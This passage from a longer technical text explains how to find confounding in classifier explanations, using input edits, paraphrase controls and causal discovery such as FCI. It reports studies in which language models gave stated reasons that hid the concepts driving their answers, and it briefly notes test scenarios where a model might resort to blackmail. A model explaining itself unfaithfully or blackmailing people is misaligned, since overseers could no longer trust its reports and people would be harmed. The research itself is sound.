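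On artificial data, where they knew the true concepts, the ordinary method stayed wrong however much data they added, while their correction came closer to the truth. On the bird data, the correction put the right species among the model's five best guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. When they deleted the concepts that each version ranked as least important and retrained the last stage, the corrected version kept a larger share of its accuracy. This suggests a better ranking, though only for predicting the label. They also report that concepts predicted from photographs agree more closely with concepts predicted from species, but the network was trained to produce that agreement.

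Averaging over a species also removes real differences between individual birds, and the average for everyone with pneumonia is of little use to a doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient has fluid in the lung. The method does not correct for a concept that is missing from the list either. Bahadori and Heckerman allow for missing concepts in their causal graph, but they fit the label to the listed concepts first and use the rest of the image only to explain what remains. As with the pseudo-concepts, any predictive information that the listed and missing concepts share is credited to the listed ones.

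This method works only if the hidden factor is unrelated to the label. Suppose water makes backs look green, and photographers take 80% of their cormorant pictures over water but only 20% of their crow pictures. The species averages would then include the effect of the reflections, and the first step would preserve the error it was meant to remove. The problem is worse in hospitals. In the hip X-rays that Badgeley and colleagues studied, the scanner and the priority of the order helped to predict the fracture, so the fracture label could not have served as an instrument. An analyst cannot test the assumption for a factor that was not recorded. If the hospital records the scanner, she can check whether it varies with the label, but she can then also adjust for it directly and does not need an instrument.

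## Testing a concept by rewriting the input

An analyst who can rerun the model has a more direct way to deal with confounding than correcting for it afterwards from logs. She changes one concept in an input, leaves the rest alone and compares the two outputs. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a classifier can process both an X-ray and an edited copy of it.

### What an edit holds fixed

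In the invented hospital's logs, severe illness linked the fluid to the portable machine's marker. Comparing two versions of the same image breaks this link because the analyst chooses which one shows the fluid and keeps everything else the same. In the previous section's model, 2A + 3B, erasing A from an image with both concepts lowers the output by 2, which is A's true effect, even if the analyst doesn't know that B exists.

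This holds only if the edit changes nothing else that the model uses, which is the surgical change that Woodward requires. Suppose her retouching software also smears the marker out of 20% of the images. The average output then falls by 2 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6. For any output of the form aA + bB, and images that contain both concepts, erasing A gives

measured effect of A = a + b × (share of images in which the edit also removes B)

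This error has the same form as the one from a concept missing from the logs, except that it depends on what the software does to B rather than on how often A and B occur together in the hospital. Better software can therefore reduce the error, but an analyst who has never heard of the marker won't think to check the corner of the picture.

### Ink on the skin, and a thermometer

Sani and colleagues describe two cases in which someone changed one feature of an image. In one, Winkler and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial neural network that detects skin cancer in magnified photographs of the skin, some of which show violet surgical markings. They compared the same images with and without the markings and found that the markings significantly affected how likely the network was to classify a lesion as cancerous. Doctors probably tend to mark the lesions that worry them, which would confound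 a comparison of marked and unmarked lesions in ordinary records. It could not confound this comparison, because each lesion appeared in both versions.

The evidence from the other case, which Nicolas Kayser-Bril reported in 2020, is weaker. Google's Vision Cloud, an image-labelling service, returned "gun" for a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar photograph of a light-skinned person. The two photographs could have differed in many other ways. When someone crudely recoloured the skin in the first photograph light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

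The recolouring almost certainly caused this change, since the object and the background stayed the same, but skin colour itself may not have been the cause. A crude beige patch can also alter the brightness of the picture and the outline of the fingers, and the new label differed from the one for the light-skinned photograph. Recolouring the hand in another shade would have helped to separate these explanations. Sani and colleagues call the experiment suggestive, which seems right for a single photograph. Google apologised and revised the service, but denied any "evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone".

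### A nurse becomes an engineer

Text is easier to edit than pictures, but a small rewording can change several things at once. Suppose a letting agency uses a model to score prospective tenants' letters out of ten. One letter reads "I'm a nurse, and I'd be so happy to come and see the flat." An analyst wants to know whether the profession affects the score, so she asks a colleague to rewrite the letter as if an engineer had sent it. He writes "I am an engineer and would like to arrange a viewing." The score rises from 6 to 8.

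She doesn't know that the model adds 0.5 for the profession, 1 for the formal tone, and 0.5 for the implied gender, because its training texts associate engineers with men. If she attributes the whole two-point difference between engineers and nurses to profession, she overstates its effect fourfold. If she replaces only the word "nurse", the tone stays the same and the score rises by 1, but half of that still comes from the implied gender. Adding "I'm a woman" to both versions removes that half and leaves the correct 0.5.

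Whether she should remove it depends on her question. An applicant who changes that one word in a real letter will gain the full point, so for them the implied gender is part of the effect, as exercise was part of the effect of weight in the first section. An auditor who wants to know whether the model rates engineers above nurses needs the 0.5. In both cases, the analyst has to know that "nurse" suggests a woman.

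Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, connect this problem to an assumption that epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance, that every way of giving a treatment has the same effect. Text edits usually violate this assumption, because an editor can change a nurse to an engineer using many different wordings, and the model may respond differently to each. If it does, the effect of the profession has no single value. Yang and colleagues write that an analyst can deal with this by specifying the edit more tightly, showing that the effect is stable across wordings, or settling for an average over them.

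### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), the largest effort to get the edits right, asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Each edit was meant to make one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent, and to leave everything else as it was. In the paper's toy example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, and the edited version calls the lobster terrible and leaves the rest unchanged. Five workers then labelled each text for the four concepts, and five rated it from one to five stars. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. For 99% of the edits, a majority of the labellers agreed that the concept had the intended value.

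Two versions of a review that differ in the label of only one concept form an edit pair. The effect of that concept on a classifier, for that review, is

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

where N gives a score for each star rating, so the effect is a list of five changes. Abraham and colleagues call it the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. An explanation method has to predict these changes without seeing the edited review, and its ICaCE-Error is the average distance between the predicted and the measured changes over all pairs.

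The distance can be calculated in several ways, which we can compare using a simpler classifier that rates reviews only as good or bad. Suppose that spoiling the lobster changes the probabilities of good and bad from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7, so the effect is (−0.5, +0.5). A method that predicts (−0.2, +0.2) gets the direction of the effect right but underestimates its size. Its cosine error, which ignores size, is 0, and its L2 error, the straight-line distance, is 0.42. A method that predicts (+0.5, −0.5) gets the size right but reverses the direction. Its cosine error is 2, the worst possible, and its L2 error is 1.41, but its normdiff error, which compares only sizes, is 0.

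People also rated the edited reviews, so Abraham and colleagues could compare how much a concept affects human ratings with how much it affects a model's. These are the average changes in star rating when a concept goes from negative to positive, for human raters and for a classifier built on BERT.

| Concept | Human raters | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
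| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the classifier's responses and people's as well aligned. That is fair for food and noise, but the classifier responded to service about 45% more strongly than people did.

Abraham and colleagues also found that a simple baseline, the "other review" method from the previous section, beat almost all the explanation methods they tested. In Gao and Chen's later comparison, the same baseline came last. The reversal may be partly due to a difference in how the two studies set up the competing regression. Abraham and colleagues subtracted the regression's own prediction for the original review instead of the classifier's actual output.

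The human edits are a good but imperfect reference. Workers often had to rewrite much of a review. On a scale from 0 for no change to 1, the distribution of edit sizes peaked at around 0.28 and again at around 0.77. The labels cover only the four concepts, so they don't show whether a worker also made the review longer, angrier or less specific.

Language models can write such edits at much lower cost, and explanations based on their edits do surprisingly well on CEBaB. *LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark, attributes this to people and language models both making the smallest edit that changes the concept. On short, simple reviews their edits come out much alike, so a good score shows how well a model imitates a human editor. The reference texts in LIBERTy come instead from interventions on a known process that generates the data, and explanations based on language models' edits fail when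 tested against them.

This failure matters more for some questions than for others. Suppose the tenant's letter also states a salary. A minimal edit changes the profession from nurse to engineer but leaves the nurse's salary, whereas an intervention on the process behind the letter would change both. The minimal edit is appropriate for testing whether the model responds to the stated profession. Estimating the score the applicant would have received after training as an engineer requires changing the salary too, and therefore knowing how profession affects pay.

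### Checking the reasons a model gives

Editing the input can also test the reasons that language models give for their answers, since a stated reason implies that some concepts mattered and others did not. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times who was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in more than 80% of the trials and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

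In the full method, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, then rewrites the question once per concept to remove that concept, and in some tests again to replace its value. The model under test answers every version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities before and after the edit, which is 0 if the edit doesn't change them. GPT-4o also reads the model's explanations and records how often they present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the measured effects and these rates. Fifty answers give noisy estimates, so a statistical model pools information across questions, on the assumption that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size.

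Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little, and the models are old. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model is asked who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks and never their wealth, yet editing the tasks had an effect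 of 0.03 and editing the wealth had an effect of 0.64. With the wealth removed, GPT-4o frequently picked the man who asked for help. The ambiguity it had cited was still there, so that ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for its original answer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identity.

As a check, they used questions whose answers the text states outright, such as who stayed in the car during an argument. All three models scored at least 0.93 on two such questions reported in full, as expected if the method works.

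The editor made mistakes, however, and Matton and colleagues print examples:

- Asked to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, GPT-4o swapped their genders as well, so any change in the answers could be due to either.
- Asked to hide a patient's gender, it deleted "man" but left "he" and "his" in the text.
- Asked to remove a patient's vital signs, it also deleted his body mass index, and left a later sentence about his blood pressure.
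- Asked to remove an ultrasound finding, it left a question that refers to the deleted finding.

They judge the edits to be generally of high quality but give no error rate. More recent work tries to prevent such mistakes with stricter instructions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the editing model to change only the clauses that state the concept, leave the others exactly as they were, and check the result for contradictions. These rules address the swapped genders and the missing body mass index, but they can't help with the word "nurse", where a single clause conveys both concepts.

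### How much of the change comes from editing at all

Even a clean edit changes some words, and language models may respond to almost any change of wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question without changing the gender, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. An analyst who had run only the gender test would have concluded that the model was sensitive to gender.

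They therefore propose pairing every edit with a control, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the same share of the text, because that share can affect how often the answer changes. For one triage question, a small Llama model changed its answer in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and in 14% when they altered 60%. They also recommend comparing answer probabilities instead of counting changed answers, because an edit can have a real effect, such as lowering a probability from 0.95 to 0.85, without changing the answer.

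With this control they revisited MedPerturb, a 2025 study that reported that language models were more sensitive than doctors to a patient's gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests on 100 patient descriptions, combining four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions, two Llama models and five measures. Only five results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved the smaller model and expressive language, such as exclamations, and none involved gender.

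Their method can detect real effects. When they swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. In another test, they asked a model to identify each person's profession from 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the person female consistently lowered the model's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Paraphrases shift answers in no particular direction, so an analyst who measures direction can detect a small but consistent shift.

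A failure to beat the paraphrase is therefore weak evidence that a concept has no effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that 100 descriptions is a small sample and that paraphrasing a clinical text may change its meaning, which would make the control too demanding.

Matton and colleagues had no paraphrase control, so some of their smaller effects may reflect general sensitivity to wording. This seems less likely for their large effects, because edits to irrelevant concepts in the same question also change the wording and so serve as a rough control. For example, changing the event that the two men had signed up for had an effect of 0.03 on GPT-4o, compared with 0.64 for wealth.

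The paraphrase control measures how much a model reacts to arbitrary rewording, but it can't detect a side effect that comes with the edit every time. In the letter, a paraphrase would keep the word "nurse" and therefore the implied gender. The one-word edit would have a much larger effect than the paraphrase, and the analyst would credit the full one-point change to the profession.

Side effects can also hide an influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined edits to the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts, in scenarios where it might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by people, by another model or in another context changed the model's behaviour relatively little. These sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or soon wrote over them. Having the model regenerate the passage itself had much larger effects, and for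 some passages it reduced the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%. So when an awkward edit changes nothing, the passage it replaced may still influence the model's behaviour.

### Concepts that editing can't reach

An edit holds unknown concepts fixed, but it doesn't reveal them. Suppose an analyst had retouched the fractures out of the hip X-rays from the first section. If the model relied on the scanner, its output would hardly have changed, and she would have learned that the fracture mattered little but not that the scanner mattered. Having GPT-4o list the concepts broadens the search (it found about 4.5 per social-bias question and 10.5 per medical question), but its lists cover only what a question states. A model may also respond to the length of a text or the order of the answer options.

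Even if she thought of the scanner, she could not easily edit its effect on the image, because nobody has a list of the traces it leaves in the pixels. She would have to match patients by scanner, as Badgeley and colleagues did, which works only if someone recorded each patient's scanner.

Some concepts can't be changed alone because other parts of the input imply them. One of the medical questions concerns a 19-year-old with anorexia who calls herself fat and refuses hospital meals. Every explanation from all three models cited the eating disorder, yet the measured effect of deleting its explicit mention was at most 0.04. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer the disorder from her behaviour. If so, the method counted correct explanations as unfaithful.

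The same thing happens whenever two passages each suffice for an answer. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so each gets an effect of zero, although deleting both would change the answer. Matton and colleagues propose editing related concepts together, which would show the effect of the group but not of each member. Finding the groups by trial would require deleting 1,023 combinations for ten concepts, and at 50 answers per combination, a single question would need more than 50,000 answers.

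Where an edit is possible, comparing its effect with the logs can reveal that a concept is missing from the list. If a listed concept is correlated with the output in the logs, no other listed concept explains the correlation, and erasing the concept does not change the output, then something off the list must influence both. In the simulation by Sani and colleagues, this comparison would have shown that the triangles did not affect the output, but it would not have identified the horizontal bar as the missing concept.

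## Finding hidden common causes with causal discovery

An analyst who can't edit a model's inputs can sometimes find evidence of a missing concept in its logs. She needs a table of which concepts each input contains and what the model returned. She can then use causal discovery, a family of methods that infer a causal graph, or a set of possible graphs, from data. Some of these methods allow for common causes that nobody recorded. Because they need only logged data, an auditor could apply them to a commercial system that she isn't allowed to query.

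### Circles, triangles and a missing bar

The simulation with shapes from the first section shows how this works. In the version that Sani and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, circles appear at random in a quarter of the images and, like horizontal bars, make triangles more likely. The classifier has two stages. A neural network detects the four shapes, and a logistic regression adds up a weight for each shape that the network finds. The weights are about 1.6 for a horizontal bar, 1.3 for a vertical bar and less than 0.1 each for circles and triangles, and the regression subtracts 1.8 from the total. The total is positive only if both bars are present, so the output is 1 for images with both bars and 0 for all others. (The 2020 preprint has a different simulation, with a network trained directly on the pixels, so nobody could be sure which shapes that network used.)

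Sani and colleagues then left the horizontal bar off the list, so the analyst sees only circles, triangles, vertical bars and outputs. If the network detects every shape correctly, their equations imply these figures:

| Images | Share with output 1 |
|---|---|
| With a triangle | 62% |
| Without a triangle | 22% |
| With a circle | 36% |
| Without a circle | 36% |
| With a triangle and a circle | 55% |
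| With a triangle but no circle | 67% |

Triangles are more common in images with an output of 1, and the vertical bar doesn't explain why. Among images with a vertical bar, triangles appear in 62% of those with output 1 and 17% of those with output 0. The output can't have caused the triangles, because a classifier doesn't change the image it receives. The triangles probably didn't cause the output either. Circles make triangles more common (53% of images with a circle have a triangle, against 30% of those without), so if triangles made an output of 1 more likely, circles would too. But the output is 1 for 36% of images with a circle and 36% of those without. The remaining explanation is a common cause that is missing from the list.

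The last two rows of the table contain another clue. When a triangle appears without a circle, a horizontal bar is more likely to have caused it, so the output is more often 1. The discount in the first section's example of ice cream and drownings worked the same way.

The circle is an instrument for the triangle, as defined in the second section. Someone could look for a similar variable in the invented hospital. Suppose some patients take a blood-pressure drug that also clears fluid from the lungs, and these patients are as likely as others to be severely ill. If they have less fluid but the classifier flags them just as often, then the classifier is not responding to the fluid.

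An annotator might well have left circles off the list, since they have nothing to do with the classifier. Any two of triangles, vertical bars and outputs would then be associated, even when the analyst held the third fixed, and she could not rule out that triangles affect the output. So a concept that is irrelevant to the classifier can be needed to detect a missing one.

### How FCI draws its graph

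The best-known algorithm that automates this reasoning is FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference, which Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with an edge that has a small circle at each end (○–○). A circle means that the data have not yet settled whether that end is an arrowhead.
2. Test whether each pair is independent, first in all cases and then among cases that are alike on one other variable, on two, and so on. Delete the edge as soon as a test finds no dependence, and note which variables the test held fixed. In the simulation, this deletes the edges from circles to vertical bars and from circles to the output.
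3. Look for variables A, B and C where edges join A to B and B to C but not A to C. If A and C were independent without holding B fixed, then B causes neither of them, so put arrowheads into B on both edges. Triangles get arrowheads from circles, from vertical bars and from the output.
4. Apply further rules that settle a circle when only one possibility is consistent with the rest of the graph.

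Sani and colleagues give the algorithm one piece of domain knowledge, that the output causes none of the concepts. This puts an arrowhead at the output on every edge that reaches it. They report that the edge between triangles and the output then has arrowheads at both ends (triangle ↔ output), while the edge between the vertical bar and the output keeps its circle at the vertical bar (vertical bar ○→ output). They used a chi-square test of independence and accepted a dependence only if its p-value was below 0.005.

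The result is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG, which summarises all the causal graphs, including those with hidden variables, that would produce the same independences. Between a concept and the output, its edges have these meanings:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| concept → output | The concept is a cause of the output, directly or through other variables. |
| concept ↔ output | The concept is not a cause of the output, and a hidden common cause links them. |
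| concept ○→ output | The concept may be a cause, or a hidden common cause may account for the association. |
| no edge | The two are independent, at least when some other variables are held fixed. |

Even a plain arrow in the PAG does not rule out a hidden common cause. If a concept affects the output and an unrecorded variable affects both, the PAG shows only the arrow. A missing edge between a concept and the output does not rule out influence either, because the concept may affect it entirely through another concept on the list.

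The circle on the vertical bar's edge is appropriate in the simulation. The vertical bar affects the output, but the true label of the image makes both bars more likely, so the association is partly confounded. With only the four recorded variables, the algorithm can't separate these influences.

A definite arrow is harder to obtain. Suppose the classifier responded only to triangles, and the list included horizontal bars. Circles and horizontal bars are independent, and both make triangles more likely, so FCI would draw two arrowheads into triangles. Neither would be associated with the output once the analyst held triangles fixed, so triangles must be a cause of the output, and FCI would draw triangle → output. To get this arrow, she would need two such concepts on her list that affect the output only through triangles.

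Methods that assume there are no hidden causes would mislead the analyst in the original simulation. The output can't affect the image, so these methods could explain the remaining association between triangles and the output only by an arrow from triangles to the output. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a 2026 review, notes more generally that fitting such a graph to the recorded variables may not preserve its causal meaning. It also distinguishes detecting confounding from identifying the confounder, which requires further information. The analyst can infer from the double-headed arrow that something is missing, but she can't learn from the table that it is a horizontal bar.

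### Coincidences and unreliable tests

The argument about circles relies on statistical faithfulness, so a coincidental cancellation could undermine it. Suppose a classifier does respond to triangles, and a triangle raises the chance of a 1 by 40 percentage points. Circles make triangles about 24 points more common, so through triangles they raise the chance of a 1 by between 9 and 10 points. If circles also directly lowered the chance by the same amount, circles and the output would again be independent. FCI would again draw triangle ↔ output, but this time it would be wrong because triangles do affect the output.

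An exact cancellation would be very unlikely. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) explain in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* that near-cancellations are much more common, and that a test may not be able to distinguish the two when the number of cases is limited. They call this almost unfaithfulness.

They also describe a problem with the number of tests. FCI deletes an edge the first time a test finds no dependence, so every additional test is another chance to delete a real edge. With 26 concepts and an output, there are 15,276 ways to hold up to four other variables fixed for a single pair. FCI usually tries only some of these, because it concentrates on variables still connected to the pair, but it can still try many. A wrong deletion also affects later steps, since the arrowheads depend on which edges are missing.

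Concepts that determine one another cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the analyst in the invented hospital records both the portable machine and its marker, which always go together. Among pictures from the same machine, the marker never varies, so it can't be associated with the flag. Among pictures with the same marker status, the machine never varies. The algorithm may delete the edge to the flag from the marker, the machine or both, even though the marker causes every flag. Sani and colleagues assume that no concept on the list determines another, and suggest that people may have to select the concepts with this in mind.

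### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues also applied FCI to two networks trained on real images. One sorts birds into nine groups, such as gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers. They used 3,538 photographs from the collection that Bahadori and Heckerman also studied, and merged the 312 annotated attributes into 26, such as wing shape and back pattern. The network classified 86.57% of 529 test images correctly. The other network separates chest X-rays with pneumonia from those without. They used 240 images, half of each kind, and the network classified 74.55% of 55 test images correctly. For concepts, they used seven findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports.

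To see how stable the graphs were, they resampled each set of images and reran FCI, 50 times for the birds and 100 times for the X-rays. They counted how often each concept had an edge of the form → or ○→ into the output. For birds, the most stable concepts were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For X-rays, they were infiltration (something denser than air in the lung tissue), effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Lung masses and nodules did not come out as important.

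Sani and colleagues also ran SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, on the same images to highlight the parts that contributed to each prediction. The highlighted areas were the bird's body or large sections of the lung. Highlighting an area can't distinguish a wing's shape from its pattern, since both are in the same place, whereas FCI can treat them as separate concepts. The comparison is a little unfair because FCI had the advantage of human annotations.

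Sani and colleagues judge the results by whether they make sense. They call the bird concepts intuitively salient and the X-ray findings reassuring, because doctors associate them with pneumonia. But nobody knew which concepts the networks used, and plausibility is weak evidence. "Fracture" would have been a plausible concept for the hip-fracture model, even though that model relied on the scanner and other hospital variables. Resampling doesn't help, because it shows only how much the answer depends on which of the 240 images are included, and every resample comes from the same 240.

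The choice of X-rays makes the result harder to interpret. The 120 images without pneumonia came from reports of "no findings", so presumably none of them shows any of the seven concepts, and every patient in the set with an effusion has pneumonia. Suppose the network ignored effusions and responded only to cloudy patches that most pneumonia patients have. Effusions would still be associated with a positive output. The same would tend to be true of every finding common enough to test. The analysis would then have no equivalent of the circle, a concept that affects effusion but is unrelated to the output, and FCI would have little chance of discovering that effusion was irrelevant. Including patients who have an effusion but not pneumonia would have given it a better chance.

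The small sample could also produce the opposite error. A finding that occurs in only a few images may appear independent of the output because there is too little data to detect the dependence. This could be why masses and nodules look unimportant.

The bird data raise similar doubts about the concepts that ranked low. Holding four attributes with five possible values each fixed splits the photographs into as many as 625 groups, with fewer than six photographs per group on average. Sani and colleagues merged attributes partly to avoid such small groups, giving blue, yellow and red one code and green, purple and orange another. A network that relied on the difference between blue and red wings could therefore seem to ignore wing colour. Bahadori and Heckerman also found that the annotations were least reliable for colour. The low ranking of wing colour may therefore reflect the annotations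 more than how the network uses colour.

### How often the double-headed arrow is right

In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) took datasets with known causal graphs, removed about 15% of the variables and checked whether discovery methods could tell which of the remaining variables shared a hidden common cause. They compared FCI with two neural networks trained on artificial datasets to produce causal graphs directly, CDFM and their own FoundCause. They also ran the comparison on simulated data from the generator that had produced FoundCause's training data.

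The table gives F1 scores for detecting hidden common causes. The score is 1 if a method flags exactly the right pairs, and low if it misses many of them or flags many wrong ones.

| Data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated datasets | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| 5 networks, variables with several effects hidden | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 14 benchmark datasets, random variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

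All of these scores are poor. On the 14 benchmark datasets, FCI flagged about 5% of all pairs and 13% of the pairs that shared a hidden cause. This is only slightly better than chance, and only about one flag in fifteen was correct. On the five networks, about half of FCI's flags were correct, but it found only 14% of the pairs that shared a hidden cause. FoundCause's lead on the benchmarks comes from two of the datasets, and without them it has the lowest average of the three.

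Part of the problem is the scoring, because FCI is not supposed to mark a pair with ↔ if one variable also causes the other. But leaving out such pairs raises its score on the benchmarks only to 0.075. Blöbaum and colleagues also used a test designed for continuous data on every dataset, including some with categorical variables, so FCI might have done better with a more suitable test.

Their control experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants to find a missing concept. They reran FCI and FoundCause on the complete benchmark tables, which included the common causes. FCI flagged 5.0% of pairs, compared with 5.4% when variables were missing, and its score was almost the same. FoundCause's results also changed very little. On average, a flag from either method did not distinguish a hidden common cause from one already in the table.

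Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes tested FCI under conditions that should suit it better, using simulated linear data that matched the independence test. Each dataset had 100 recorded variables, 10 hidden ones and 1,000 cases. Only 4.4% of FCI's ↔ edges joined variables that shared a hidden direct cause. For 82% of its ordinary arrows, the first variable did cause the second, directly or indirectly. Only one of the 20 runs produced a graph that obeyed all the rules that define a PAG.

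Ramsey and colleagues propose a new method, FCIT, which first searches for the best-fitting graph without hidden variables and then runs a smaller number of targeted tests. All of its graphs were valid, and 93% of its ordinary arrows were correct. But in the runs with 100 variables, none of its ↔ edges was correct, and the best method got only 9.7% of them right. Ramsey and colleagues advise treating ↔ edges in large models with caution.

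They also tried a deliberately crude method called LV-Dumb, which skips the tests for hidden causes and never draws ↔. It performed about as well as FCIT on the other measures and was slightly faster. It could match FCIT because hidden common causes account for only a small share of the edges in these graphs. A discovery method can therefore have high overall accuracy and still be unable to find a missing concept.

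Explaining a classifier may be easier than these tests, because the analyst often has fewer concepts, perhaps many more logged cases, and the knowledge that the output causes none of the concepts. Neither study reports giving FCI any such knowledge. FCI gave the right answer in the simulation with shapes, which had four recorded variables and a strong hidden cause. The X-ray experiment had eight variables but only 240 images, and the bird experiment had 27 variables. Someone could test the method under realistic conditions by building another classifier whose inputs are known, hiding each of its concepts in turn, and counting how often FCI draws the right ↔ edges. For now, a ↔ edge is a reason to look for a missing concept, and the analyst should check it with an edit if she can.

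### Clues other than independence

Some researchers look for patterns that independence tests don't use. *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding* (2026) uses noise whose spread varies from case to case. Its simulations include three hidden common causes and no valid instrument, so no variable can do what circles did for triangles.

Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Don't Confound Yourself*, assumes that the mechanisms of a causal system carry no information about one another. If how staff choose a machine in some hospital has nothing to do with how fluid forms in the lungs, learning about one should not help predict the other. A hidden variable can make mechanisms appear connected. Kaltenpoth looks for such connections within a single causal model and in how mechanisms change across settings. An auditor with data from many hospitals might therefore notice that the link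 between fluid and flags changes whenever the amount of fluid does, and suspect a common cause. The assumption that mechanisms are independent, like statistical faithfulness, may be wrong in a particular case.

Adding experimental data to the logs may help more. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) extends FCI to data that include interventions on some of the variables. In its simulations, which include two or three hidden common causes, earlier methods could infer false causal relations where the new method found the true ones. An analyst could combine a few good edits with a large log. Sani and colleagues mention this possibility but did not try it.

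### Where the concepts come from

All these methods start from a list of concepts, and people have to annotate every image with them. A ↔ edge adds to this work, because the analyst must think of new concepts, annotate the images with them and run the analysis again. Sani and colleagues looked for a way to extract concepts automatically and found none that suited their purpose.

One method that Sani and colleagues considered learns the smallest change to an image that would change the model's output. Applied to a photograph of an oriole, it changes some of the pixels, but the difference may not correspond to anything a person could name, such as a longer bill, and then nobody can use it to annotate the other photographs. Another method uses a network that already detects objects such as boats and bicycles, but somebody had to label those objects first. Methods that compress images without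 labels avoid this work, but their summary variables often mean nothing to people. Sani and colleagues describe a trade-off between how far the data determine the features and how well people can interpret them. They conclude that human judgment may be indispensable in choosing the concepts, and may even be desirable when checking an algorithm for bias.

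## Explaining a model when the causal graph is incomplete

An analyst's domain knowledge can be incomplete in several ways. She may leave out a variable, like the horizontal bar in the simulation with shapes. She may have every variable she needs but not know which way the arrow between two of them points. Or her variables may have the wrong level of detail, so that one covers several things with different effects, or several cover the same thing.

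Too little detail can leave an effect without a definite value. Suppose annotators write "cloudy patch" for both fluid and old scars, and a classifier adds 4 points to its output for fluid and nothing for scars. A patch then adds 2 points on average in a hospital where half of the patches are fluid, and 3.2 in one where 80% are. Both figures are correct, and more images won't make them agree. Too much detail can also be a problem. In the invented hospital, the portable machine and its marker always appeared together, so a discovery algorithm could not determine which one the classifier used.

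No level of detail suits every purpose. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of a broken vase. Cracks spreading through a network of molecules could explain the break, but most people want to know that the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. They argue that people get by with "good enough" causal models, which they improve by acting and watching what happens. They would like machine learning researchers to focus less on mathematical guarantees and more on models that people can act on. This is good advice for anyone who can easily try again, but a rejected loan applicant who follows a wrong explanation may need two years to find out that it was wrong.

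### Savings and debts

An arrow of unknown direction causes problems even if the list contains everything the model uses. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 2 points for having no debts (A) and 3 points for having savings (B), so the score is 2A + 3B. Half of the applicants have no debts. Of these, 80% have savings, compared with 20% of those with debts. The figures are the same as in the earlier example with a missing concept, but B is now on the list and the analyst knows its weight. She wants to tell applicants how much paying off their debts would raise their score on average.

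The answer depends on why savings and freedom from debt go together:

- If people without debts find it easier to save, A causes B. Paying off debts then adds 2 points directly and makes savings 60 percentage points more likely, which adds another 1.8. The total effect is 3.8.
- If people use their savings to pay off debts, B causes A. Someone who clears her debts by other means gains no savings, so the effect is 2.
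- If a well-paid job leads to both, clearing the debts again has no influence on savings, and the effect is 2.

Data on savings and debts alone cannot distinguish these stories. Suppose that, in the last one, half of the applicants have a well-paid job. Of these, 90% have savings and 87.5% have no debts, compared with 10% and 12.5% of the others. Then 40% of all applicants have savings and no debts, 10% have both savings and debts, 10% have neither, and 40% have debts and no savings. The other two stories can produce the same table. Recording people's jobs would let the analyst test the last story, because if it is true, savings and debts are unrelated among people with the same kind of job, but it would not help her tell the first two apart.

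The model gives 2 points for A in every story, so the uncertainty doesn't affect an explanation of the function or an auditor who only wants to know what happens when someone edits the form. It does matter to the applicant, who has to act in the world.

### Graphs that fit the same data

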